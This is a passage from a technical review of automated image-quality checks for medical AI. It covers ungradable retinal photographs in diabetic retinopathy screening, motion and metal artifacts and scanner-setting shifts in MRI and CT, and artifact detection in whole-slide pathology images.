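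### Ungradable rates in trials and clinics

Later trials report even lower ungradable rates than the IDx-DR trial. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues tested AEYE-DS, which allows the same six attempts but needs only one photograph per eye. In their first study, 0.9% remained ungradable, and 88% of participants avoided dilation. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. Needing fewer photographs probably explains part of the improvement. If each photograph independently had a 90% chance of being adequate, all four that IDx-DR needs would be adequate for 66% of patients, while both that AEYE-DS needs would be adequate for 81%.

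*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 26 of 999 eyes were ungradable in a subset of its trial of a third system, EyeArt.

Rates in routine use are often much higher. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of deployed systems, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. It also cites a study in which the software rejected 36% and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

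In an early study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using Google's system. They report that clinics with limited resources had difficulty producing photographs that met the system's quality thresholds. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images.

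Google's researchers changed the procedure as a result. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and automatic referrals ended. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey but gave the specialists more images to read.

The rate was similar years later in India, where Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The system classified 20.9% as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for a panel of ophthalmologists. Brant and colleagues say the developers deliberately set a strict threshold so that the disease model would receive better photographs.

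An image-quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* evaluated another system at a community health centre in India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software accepted 46 of them. Its very low ungradable rate therefore seems to reflect a lenient check rather than good photography. If the human graders were right, the system was issuing results for eyes it could not assess, and errors could go unnoticed.

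| System and setting | What was counted | Ungradable according to the system |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, trial (Abràmoff and colleagues) | patients, after up to six attempts | 3.9% |
| AEYE-DS, first trial (Dvey-Aharon and colleagues) | images, after up to six attempts | 0.9% |
| EyeArt, part of a trial | eyes | 2.6% |
| Google, Thai clinics | images | more than 20% |
| Google, India (Brant and colleagues) | one photograph per patient | 20.9% |
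| Another system, Indian health centre | eyes | 0.6% |

These rates are not directly comparable. Operators in India could take up to three photographs per eye, so a patient whose sampled photograph was ungradable may have had a better one. The IDx-DR trial's rate would have been about 27% without dilation, no better than the clinics' rate. Both the IDx-DR and AEYE-DS trials also excluded people who reported blurred vision, which must have removed some people with cataract, a clouding of the lens that also blurs photographs.

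The rate of ungradable eyes can understate how many eyes go ungraded. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a pilot study in Oslo, EyeArt reported both eyes as ungradable whenever one was. The researchers got around this by uploading each eye's images twice, as if they came from both eyes.

### Counting the ungradable patients

A system's reported accuracy depends on how researchers count the patients whose images it rejected. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have disease. The photographs of 100 people are ungradable, and 20 of those 100 have disease. Of the 80 diseased people with gradable photographs, the model detects 72.

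Sensitivity is the share of diseased people that a test finds. If $D$ is the number of diseased people, $U$ the number of them with ungradable photographs and $T$ the number the model finds, there are three ways to calculate it:

$$\frac{T}{D-U} = \frac{72}{80} = 90\% \qquad \frac{T}{D} = \frac{72}{100} = 72\% \qquad \frac{T+U}{D} = \frac{92}{100} = 92\%$$

The first calculation leaves out the ungradable patients. The second counts them as missed, which is accurate if they go home without follow-up. The third treats them all as referred, which catches the 20 people with disease but adds 80 unnecessary referrals.

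A developer can raise sensitivity on gradable photographs simply by making the gate stricter. If the gate also rejected the photographs of the eight diseased people whom the model missed, this sensitivity would rise from 90% to 100%, but the model would still find only 72 diseased people.

The same calculation works for the IDx-DR trial, where the system detected disease in 173 of the 198 diseased participants with gradable photographs. Of the 33 people whose images it rejected, 10 also had disease.

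| How ungradable patients count | Invented example | IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 87.4% |
| As missed | 72% | 83.2% |
| As referred | 92% | 88.0% |
| Needless referrals among them | 80 | 23 |

The three figures are fairly close in the trial because so few patients were ungradable. At the rates in Thailand or India, the choice of figure would matter far more, but many studies don't give readers enough information to choose. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a scoping review, found that most studies excluded images that human graders had called ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that the studies it reviewed lack data on ungradable images, so the dropout rate is unknown.

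Referring everyone with an ungradable photograph causes many false alarms if the photographs are poor. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, two physicians graded photographs from a handheld camera, and ungradable ones counted as positive. Their specificity, the share of healthy eyes they correctly cleared, was 70.4% and 76.2% without pupil dilation and 89.2% and 91.5% with it. Dilation reduced false alarms by nearly two-thirds, while sensitivity changed little.

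In the invented example, disease is more than twice as common among ungradable patients as among the rest. Real differences are probably smaller. Abràmoff and colleagues found disease in 30% of the rejected patients and 24% of the others, but 33 patients are too few to show whether the difference is real. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 799 people in a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had an eye examination within a year after an ungradable photograph. It concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them. Even so, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and 2.9% had swelling of the macula, so sending such patients home without an examination would be a serious mistake.

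### Who gets turned away

Older people's photographs are much more likely to be ungradable. In India, Google's system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest cloudy lenses and pupils that don't widen fully as reasons, though they had no photographs of the front of the eye to confirm this. At the Indian health centre with the lenient gate, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders couldn't read had cataracts.

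The IDx-DR trial showed a similar pattern. Among the 73 participants whom Abràmoff and colleagues could not fully analyse, 48% had a lens that was cloudy or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the others, but the researchers did not find a significant difference by race. The system had rejected only 33 of the 73. The other 40 lacked a reference grade, so these comparisons describe everyone left out of the full analysis, not just the people the system rejected.

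*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that, in a large British health study, participants with an ungradable retinal image in at least one eye were older, had more illnesses, lived in more deprived areas, and were more likely to be male and non-White. A screening programme that reports accuracy only for gradable photographs therefore provides the least information about people who may already have trouble getting care.

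For some patients, another photograph won't help. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* tracked 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% were ungradable again. The Scottish programme is meant to examine such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for viewing the eye directly. A patient with a dense cataract needs this examination more than another photograph, and a referral may lead to cataract treatment even when it wasn't needed for retinopathy.

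Clinics may not be able to dilate pupils on the spot. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that only eye-care providers can give the drops, partly because of liability risks, although Abràmoff and colleagues' trial used the drops in primary care offices. Where staff cannot dilate pupils, the patients most likely to fail the image-quality check, often older people, have to make a second trip to get any result.

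### Skin photographs taken by patients

Patients who photograph their own skin for a remote consultation do so without a trained operator or a standard camera. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a literature review, reports low-quality rates of about 5% to 20% for images taken by trained clinicians and about 10% to 40% for images submitted by patients. The studies don't share a definition of quality. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* notes that researchers use different scales for skin images taken through a magnifying instrument and leave terms such as "poor" undefined.

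Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, trained a network called ImageQX on 26,635 photographs to assess image quality and identify the likely fault, which could be bad framing, bad lighting, blur, low resolution or the wrong distance from the skin. A patient who is told that a photo was taken from too far away can correct it more easily than one who is told only that it was rejected.

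The timing of that feedback matters because many patients never send a second photograph. In *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, people who had been treated for melanoma, a skin cancer, photographed any skin changes that worried them. A clinician considered 79 of 188 initial submissions good enough for a decision. For the other submissions, patients returned the requested photograph in 48 cases but not in the remaining 61. A check on the phone could prompt patients to retake a poor photograph immediately. However, a check that rejected all blur would have discarded some useful images, since at least nine of the 79 must have been blurred, given that only 45 photographs were in focus and 25 had no recorded focus.

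## Motion, metal and unfamiliar scanner settings in MRI and CT

An MRI scanner takes about five minutes to make one detailed brain scan, and everything it measures in that time goes into the same image. CT is faster, but software still has to reconstruct each slice from X-ray measurements at many angles. With either scanner, a fault in a few measurements can spread across the image and produce an artifact, a feature that isn't in the patient.

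### How the artifacts arise

An MRI scanner doesn't record an image point by point. Each measurement describes one pattern of stripes running across the whole slice, and the sum of all the patterns is the image. The grid of measurements, k-space, fills up line by line while the patient lies in the scanner. If the head moves a distance $d$ across a pattern with $k$ stripes per millimetre, the measurement changes by a factor of

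$$e^{-2\pi i k d}$$

A movement of 2 mm shifts stripes that are 4 mm apart by half a cycle, so bright bands land where dark ones belong, but it shifts stripes that are 100 mm apart by only a fiftieth of a cycle. Fine detail therefore degrades first, and the image blurs. Movement during the scan leaves lines that don't fit together. If the patient moves only before the scan, all the lines shift together and the image is sharp. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025), regular movement such as breathing produces ghosts, which are displaced copies of the anatomy, and irregular movement produces diffuse noise.

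Head motion during an MRI scan can imitate disease by making the cortex, the brain's outer layer, appear thinner, which can also be a sign of dementia. In *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026) added simulated movement to brain scans of 20 young people and measured the cortex with standard software. Each extra millimetre of movement reduced the measured thickness by about 0.15 mm, roughly as much as six years of age did in the same statistical model.

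MRI scanners use small differences in the magnetic field to locate signals. Metal distorts that field, so the signal appears in the wrong place or disappears. Some MRI sequences detect bleeding because old blood also disturbs the field. On these, the dark patch around a metal clip can look like a haemorrhage or hide one. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* that such artifacts are hard to avoid when the metal was surgically implanted, as with a cochlear implant or an aneurysm clip.

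In CT, metal blocks nearly all the X-rays along some paths, leaving little but noise (photon starvation). It also absorbs low-energy X-rays more than high-energy ones, so the remaining beam penetrates tissue more easily than the reconstruction software accounts for (beam hardening). The software spreads both errors along the path of the beam as bright and dark streaks. Fresh blood is bright on CT, so bright streaks can be mistaken for it and dark streaks can hide it.

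Shortening an MRI scan or lowering the dose of a CT scan can also degrade the image. If an MRI scanner samples k-space too sparsely, it produces aliasing, in which one part of the anatomy appears on top of another. Halving the dose of a CT scan increases noise by about 40%, because relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of X-ray photons. The added noise can hide a small, faint lesion.

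### Hand-built quality measures

MRIQC is a widely used program for checking the quality of brain MRI scans. As described by Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017), it computes 14 kinds of measure, which give 64 numbers per scan. One compares the signal with the noise in the air around the head. Another measures stray signal in that air, where ghosts are easy to find because there should be no signal. A set of decision trees then uses the numbers to accept or exclude the scan.

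Esteban and colleagues trained a quality classifier on 1,101 scans from 17 sites that two experts had labelled "accept", "doubtful" or "exclude". On 100 scans that both experts rated, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.39. It rose to 0.51 when "doubtful" counted as "accept", which is how the classifier treated it. A classifier trained on such labels can't be expected to match either expert closely.

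Performance also depended on whether the training data included scans from the same site. The AUROC was about 0.87 when the same sites appeared in both training and testing, but 0.71 when the researchers held out one whole site at a time. On 265 scans from two new sites, accuracy was 76%, only slightly better than the 72% from accepting every scan. The classifier detected only 21 of the 75 scans that the expert had excluded. About 18% of the new scans had a ghost artifact that did not appear in the training data, but even without those scans, the classifier detected only 46% of the bad ones.

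The chosen version rescales each measure using the median and spread of other scans from the same site, so a new clinic would have to collect a batch of scans before it could use it to screen incoming ones.

Many of MRIQC's measures also require software to separate grey from white matter first, which can fail on routine hospital scans. Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, ran a standard program for this on scans from Paris hospitals. It failed on 2 of 50 scans with good contrast, 12 of 50 with very poor contrast and 7 of 16 with severe noise. MRIQC is therefore likely to be least dependable on the scans that are most important to catch. A failed separation could be a reason to reject a scan, but in this study people had to find the failures by eye.

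MRIQC is still in use. *WebMRIQC* (2026) runs the unmodified program through a browser for hospitals without the necessary computers. Researchers have also used MRIQC's predictions to evaluate newer tools. *BrainQCNet*, a neural network for the same task, used its predictions on 799 scans as the "ground truth". High agreement would then mean that the network had reproduced MRIQC's errors as well as its correct predictions.

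### Networks trained on rated scans and simulated motion

A neural network can detect motion directly from the image, without separating the tissues. According to *A systematic review of (semi-)automatic quality control of T1-weighted MRI scans*, the first network for detecting motion used scans of 16 volunteers, who lay still for one scan and tilted their heads on purpose during another. Patients' movements are usually less controlled. *Applications of Deep Learning to Neuro-Imaging Techniques* reports accuracies of at least 97% for the head and at least 75% for the abdomen.

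Loizillon and colleagues had 3,660 hospital scans for training, which two people had rated for motion, noise and contrast. Because rating is slow, they first trained networks on clean research scans to which they had added artificial faults, then retrained the last layers on the hospital scans. The table gives the balanced accuracy for motion, which is the average of the accuracies on scans with and without motion, so guessing scores 50%.

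| Test | Severe motion | Moderate motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated motion, before retraining | 100% | 99.5% |
| Hospital scans, rated scans only in training | 73.8% | 58.3% |
| Hospital scans, simulated motion first | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Human raters against their own consensus | 86.2% | 73.2% |

Simulation helped, but near-perfect results on simulated motion did not predict results on patients. For overall quality, the networks identified bad scans with a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, against 91.6% for the raters. The raters' figures are somewhat inflated, because each rater's opinion contributed to the consensus they were scored against. The 385 test scans came from the same group of 39 hospitals as the training scans, so these results are weak evidence of performance at hospitals outside the group.

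Bricout and colleagues trained their network on simulated motion alone and tested it far more widely. They picked 449 nearly motion-free scans and made 300 corrupted versions of each. The network had to predict how far the head had moved, using a single number that combines rotation and translation:

$$E = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}R^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{\top}A) + \lVert t + A x_c \rVert^2}$$

Here $t$ is the translation between two head positions, $A$ is the rotation matrix minus the identity, $x_c$ is the centre of the scan and $R$ is 82.5 mm, roughly the radius of a head. A pure 2 mm translation gives $E = 2$ mm, and a 2-degree rotation about the centre gives about 1.8 mm.

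They then tried the network on scans of 148 adults who had stayed still or nodded on cue. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with neuroradiologists' ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the scans in the same order. An earlier version did slightly better on simulated scans ($R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect prediction), but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.11. The final version succeeded on real scans because its training included random changes in noise, blur and contrast, which presumably stopped it from relying on the look of one scanner's images.

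The researchers had no motion ratings for the other 14 datasets, so they checked instead whether higher scores went with a thinner cortex. After adjusting for age and sex, they found this pattern in 12 of the 15 datasets overall. This is weaker evidence, since a disorder that thins the cortex and makes patients restless would produce the same pattern.

Simulated labels are also flawed, because the damage to an image depends on when the patient moves as well as how far, as *Automated detection of motion artifacts in brain MR images using deep learning* (2024) points out. The centre of k-space holds the low spatial frequencies that carry most of the contrast, so a small movement while the scanner samples the centre can do more harm than a large one while it samples the edge.

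### Checking the raw data

A detector that works from k-space can look for the movement itself and could alert the operator while the patient is still in the scanner. Jang, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Clinical evaluation of k-space correlation informed motion artifact detection*, compare each line with the one before it:

$$D_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{i\left(\varphi_{m,n-1} - \varphi_{m,n}\right)}$$

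Each line holds $N$ measurements, and $\varphi_{m,n}$ is the phase of measurement $m$ on line $n$, which gives the position of its stripes. $D_n$ depends only on the phase differences between neighbouring lines, not on signal strength. Movement across the lines makes the phase of $D_n$ jump, and movement along them makes its terms differ and partly cancel. A network converts the resulting curves into a severity score.

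Jang and colleagues trained the network on simulated motion and tested it on 329 real slices from seven patients and five volunteers. The $R^2$ was 0.75, measured against another automated tool that scored the finished images. They also collected human ratings and describe the match as good, but give no number. All the patient scans used one sequence on one scanner model. A gate that receives only finished images from the hospital archive can't use this method.

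### Artifacts and wrong answers

Krag and colleagues tested Apollo, a commercial tool approved for use in Europe, on MRI scans of 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. Two readers agreed that 57 of the scans had motion artifacts. The tool's accuracy for haemorrhage was 67% on those scans and 88% on the rest. Nearly all the additional errors were false alarms. Among patients without a haemorrhage, false alarms occurred in 18 of 54 (33%) with motion artifacts and 85 of 709 (12%) without them. The accuracy of the original radiology reports fell less, from nearly 100% to 93%. The tool's accuracy for tumours and for stroke from a blocked vessel did not change significantly.

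Age may explain part of the difference. Patients with motion artifacts averaged 78 years old, and Apollo is designed for people aged 15 to 75. The accuracy comparison doesn't adjust for age. It also depends on which patients are judged to have moved, since individual readers saw motion in 11% to 25% of scans and the kappa between readers was 0.36.

The tool was wrong about haemorrhage in 104 patients, but 85 of them had no motion artifact, so even a perfect motion detector could have prevented at most 19 of the errors.

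The share was larger in a British audit of qER, a tool that flags haemorrhage on head CT. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals and reports 69 false alarms. The auditing radiologists attributed 21 of these to motion, more than to any other cause, and 15 to tumours that looked like blood. They attributed none of the 16 missed haemorrhages to motion. The audit doesn't give the number of scans with motion but no false alarm, so we can't tell from it how much motion raises the risk. Some authors work for the company that makes qER, whose warnings already list artifacts and metal implants as causes of inaccurate results.

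*Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* tested another haemorrhage detector on 435 head CTs and found no relevant difference in performance on scans with artifacts. With so few scans, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only 56.7% of the detector's alarms were correct, so many of its errors had causes other than artifacts.

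### Scanner settings that leave no visible flaw

A scan without artifacts can still look different from the training scans if it was taken with different settings. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how this affects models that predict survival. They divided CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer into two groups, by one setting at a time. For each setting, they trained models on scans from the larger group, then tested them on 100 other scans from that group and 100 from the smaller, unfamiliar group.

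The models predicted four outcomes: overall survival and, separately, survival without the cancer returning at its original site, nearby, or elsewhere in the body. The C-index measures accuracy as the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Setting | Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans | Effect on the image | Fall in C-index across the four outcomes |
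|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.976–1.172 mm | 0.805–0.969 mm | finer, noisier | 0.027–0.126 |
| Exposure time | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms | less noisy | 0.040–0.299 |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2.5 mm | smoother, blurrier | 0.001–0.163 |
| Tube current | 300 | 305–490 | less noisy | 0.053–0.137 |

Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons, including those where the unfamiliar scans were less noisy. A check for noise would have passed those less noisy scans, or even scored them higher than the familiar ones.

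The size of the falls is much less certain. The largest, from 0.891 to 0.593, was for cancer returning elsewhere in the body. Only 293 of the 2,366 patients had this outcome, or about 12 in a test set of 100. The models for the other three settings reached only 0.71 to 0.76 on familiar scans, so the test set that gave 0.891 may have been easy. Patients scanned with different settings may also have differed in other ways, such as the year of their treatment.

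Zhao and colleagues then tested nine existing detectors, most of which judge an image by a classifier's outputs. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, and a value below 0.5 means that a detector tended to rate familiar scans as more unfamiliar than unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to the logits. Classifiers usually produce higher logits for familiar images. Their survival model, however, divides time into eight intervals, and because few patients die or relapse early on, training pushes the logits far below zero. On unfamiliar scans the logits rise towards zero, which many of the detectors score as more familiar.

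Their alternative, HazardDev, uses the hazard $h(t_i \mid x)$, the predicted chance that the event happens in interval $i$ if it hasn't happened before. It subtracts the average hazard in the training set, $\bar{h}(t_i)$, and adds up the differences:

$$\text{HazardDev}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left( h(t_i \mid x) - \bar{h}(t_i) \right)$$

This gave average AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59, still close to guessing. The formula also has a weakness that Zhao and colleagues don't discuss: the training average is the same for every patient, so the score only ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A patient with a very poor outlook gets a high score even on a familiar scan, and one with an unusually low hazard is rated the most familiar.

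A clinic wouldn't need any of the ten detectors to catch these shifts. Zhao and colleagues took the settings from the DICOM headers, so a rule comparing each header with the training range would separate the two groups perfectly. A change of protocol also affects every later patient, so it is easier to notice when many scans are monitored together. Neither check shows whether the change does harm. HazardDev's scores don't show this either, since the rank correlation between how well it detected a shift and how far the C-index fell was only 0.05.

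### Acceptable to a radiologist or to the model

Most of these quality detectors are trained on human ratings or have to match them, and radiologists rate a scan by whether a person can read it. A scan that passes that test may still be unsuitable for a model. *Estimating Head Motion from MR-Images* (2023) reports that head movement biases brain measurements even after people have checked the scans by eye, and it describes a network trained to estimate movement too subtle for experts to see. A radiologist looking for a tumour could reasonably accept such a scan, while software that tracks the thickness of the cortex might report a loss that hasn't happened. The cleaner CT scans in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark would probably satisfy a radiologist too.

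A scan with an obvious fault may also be good enough for the model. In the Danish study, Apollo was right about stroke from a blocked vessel in 48 of the 57 patients with motion artifacts. A gate that rejected all 57 scans would have prevented many false haemorrhage alarms but withheld these 48 correct answers. Such strokes were also more common in these patients (40%) than in the others (27%). Accepting the scans for detecting blocked-vessel stroke but rejecting them for detecting haemorrhage would make more sense. To set such limits, developers would have to measure the model's errors at each level of motion, separately for each finding, and repeat this whenever they change the model.

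## Quality control of whole-slide pathology images

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. Many laboratories now scan these slides, so a model can analyse the resulting whole-slide images. Some faults in these images come from the scanner, but many are already on the slide.

### From tissue to tiles

In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, a test of the quality-control program GrandQC, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) describe how a large Portuguese laboratory prepares and scans slides. Technicians preserve a biopsy in formaldehyde, replace its water with paraffin wax and cut slices 3 micrometres thick. Machines stain each slice with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, and put a glass coverslip over it. A scanner then photographs the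 slide at 0.26 micrometres per pixel.

Folds form when a tissue slice creases as it is placed on the glass, and air bubbles form under the coverslip. Too much or too little dye changes the colour of the whole slide. Pathologists sometimes write on the glass, and the ink appears in any later scan. Blur can come from the scanner's focus, a thick slice, or the glue under the coverslip.

At this resolution, a piece of tissue 15 mm square is about 58,000 pixels wide. Neural networks can't process such an image whole, so software divides it into tiles, about 50,000 of them if each is 256 pixels wide. In multiple-instance learning, a common approach, one network computes features for each tile and another combines them into a single prediction for the slide, giving some tiles more weight than others. The second network combines features from blurred and sharp tiles alike, and its prediction doesn't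 show that some tiles were blurred.

Models can be more sensitive to blur than pathologists are. Borrecho and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderate blur that a pathologist could still tolerate made a model classify 4.95% of tumours as benign.

### Hand-built measures

HistoQC, a widely used open-source program, uses hand-designed measures of properties such as brightness and colour to mark areas with pen, bubbles, slide edges or blur. It also searches for slides that differ from the rest of a collection, which makes it useful for finding stain faults.

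In *HistoART*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration show in more detail how such measures work. Texture measures count how often pixels of given grey levels lie next to each other. A sharp tile has many abrupt changes from light to dark, and a blurred one has few. Frequency measures split the tile into coarse and fine patterns, and blur weakens the fine ones. Colour measures record hue and saturation, which help detect ink and blood. A conventional classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the tile contains an artifact.

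Kahaki and colleagues compared this approach with two neural networks. The hand-built measures had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.977 for a standard image network and 0.995 for a network pretrained on 100,000 pathology slides. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.994 to 0.995, which is believable only if the test tiles are independent. But all 10,258 tiles came from ten slides, and tiles from the same slide share a stain, a scanner and often the same bubble.

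Hand-built colour rules can also fail when another laboratory's stain looks different, as Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*. They argue for networks that learn from examples instead.

### Networks trained on outlined artifacts

GrandQC is such a system. Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024), in *GrandQC*, trained two networks on slides that analysts had outlined by hand:

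1. The first network works at very low magnification and separates tissue from bare glass. Its training set had 208 slides.
2. The second network examines the tissue at higher magnification and gives each pixel one label: clean tissue, fold, blur, pen, air bubble or slide edge, or dark spot or foreign object. Its training set had 420 slides.
3. The program combines the labels into a map, which other software can use to exclude the affected areas.

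The second network takes less than a minute per slide on an ordinary computer with a graphics card. Because it labels artifacts by type, users can ignore a type that it detects unreliably. For example, GrandQC sometimes mislabels the pigment in heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye as air bubbles. GrandQC doesn't check for stain faults, so Weng and colleagues recommend using tools such as HistoQC to find them.

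Weng and colleagues report a Dice score, the measure of overlap, of 0.919 to 0.938, depending on the magnification. For any one label, it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels to which both the program and the analyst gave the label, $FP$ the number to which only the program gave it, and $FN$ the number to which only the analyst did. The label here is *clean tissue*, not artifact, which makes a large difference. Suppose 90% of the tissue on a slide is clean and a program labels all of it clean. Its Dice score for clean tissue is 180/190, or 0.947, but its score for artifacts is zero. Weng and colleagues' test slides probably had a smaller share of clean tissue than this, because a technician had produced artifacts on them deliberately. Their score is therefore more of an achievement than the example suggests, but it doesn't directly measure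 how well GrandQC outlines artifacts.

Weng and colleagues contrast GrandQC's score of 0.938 with a score of 0.54 for HistoQC. The HistoQC score comes from a separate analysis of artifact detection on 49 other slides, so the gap is not a fair measure of GrandQC's lead. In a better comparison, they also ran HistoQC and two other programs on their own 318 test slides, all from one department, and found GrandQC clearly superior.

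### Diffusion models fitted to clean tissue

Outlining artifacts on hundreds of slides is slow, and a network trained this way may miss types that nobody outlined. An alternative is to train only on clean tissue and flag whatever the model reconstructs badly, a principle that researchers also use for brain MRI. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published detector of this kind in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*. It works as follows:

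1. Software adds random noise to clean tiles, and a diffusion model learns to remove it.
2. To check a new slide, the software adds a fixed amount of noise to each tile and runs the model.
3. It measures the error at each position. Clean tissue should have a low error, because the model has learned what such tissue looks like under the noise. A fold or an ink mark should have a higher one.
4. It smooths the map of errors and picks a threshold for each slide. Positions above the threshold count as artifact, after a final step that fills small gaps and removes specks.

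The error can be computed from the noise itself. In a follow-up, *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) use

$$e_u = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\hat{\epsilon}_{c,u} - \epsilon_{c,u}\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon_{c,u}$ is the noise added at position $u$ in channel $c$, $\hat{\epsilon}_{c,u}$ is the model's estimate of it, and $C$ is 16, the number of channels in the compressed version of the tile.

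A large error means that the tissue is unlike the training tiles, but the tissue may still be normal. The colour filter used to assemble the original training set skipped pale areas, including much of the fat and the air sacs of the lung, which are normal but mostly empty space. The detector then flagged such tissue as artifact. In the follow-up, Moutselos and Maglogiannis chose the training tiles with a different filter, and the share of tissue wrongly flagged on clean slides fell from 10.2% to 1.6%. On 55 clean images from other centres, it fell only from about 23% to 18%, and that change was too uncertain to confirm an improvement.

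### What a benchmark of 24 slides can show

The original diffusion detector's designers reported that it achieved an F1 score (equivalent to Dice) of 0.784 for artifacts, compared with 0.762 for GrandQC. In Moutselos and Maglogiannis' reconstruction, the diffusion detector scored 0.688, below GrandQC's 0.755.

Neither result settles which is better. The test set has 24 slides, of which 13 contain artifacts, and four of these carry 70% of the annotated pixels that count towards the score. A method that happens to do well on those four gets a good score whatever it does on the others. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally important slides:

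$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of scored artifact pixels on slide $i$. The value would be 13 if all thirteen slides had equal numbers of these pixels, but it is 6.2.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis randomly resampled the test slides 20,000 times and recalculated the scores. The 95% interval for the diffusion detector's F1 was 0.468 to 0.843. The interval for GrandQC's lead was −0.068 to 0.213, which includes zero. The lead also depended on a scoring choice. The benchmark has no label for dark spots, and when the researchers stopped counting GrandQC's dark-spot pixels as artifact, its F1 fell to 0.691, nearly equal to the diffusion detector's.

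GrandQC found more of every artifact type than the reconstructed detector, including 98% of the pen marks compared with 53%. Some of that gap may be because the reconstruction was trained on only 2,185 clean tiles, compared with the 63,000 reported for the original. The original's published figure for pen marks was 87%.

Small differences between closely related models are easier to establish, because both tend to do poorly on the same slides. The original model was trained with an added term that separates clean tiles from artifact tiles, meant mainly to catch folds and bubbles. The term raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.688, and a second training run confirmed the gain. But only the detection of pen marks, already the most conspicuous artifact, improved reliably.

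GrandQC scored much lower in a third test. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own network on three collections of tissue regions. Their network had Dice scores of 0.413 to 0.456 for artifacts, and GrandQC's were lower by 0.243 to 0.286.

| Test of GrandQC | What the score measures | Dice |
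|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, 318 slides | clean tissue | 0.919–0.938 |
| Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 21 of the 24 slides | four artifact types together | 0.755 |
| Parreño Centeno and colleagues, three collections | one broad artifact class | about 0.13–0.21 |

The last row, calculated from the differences, probably understates GrandQC's usefulness. Parreño Centeno and colleagues also count surgical dye, formalin pigment and knife marks as artifacts, and GrandQC has no labels for these. They trained their own network on outlines drawn under the same rules as the test outlines. Still, a laboratory can't use a Dice score from any of these studies to predict performance on its own slides.

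### A tissue filter that removes blur

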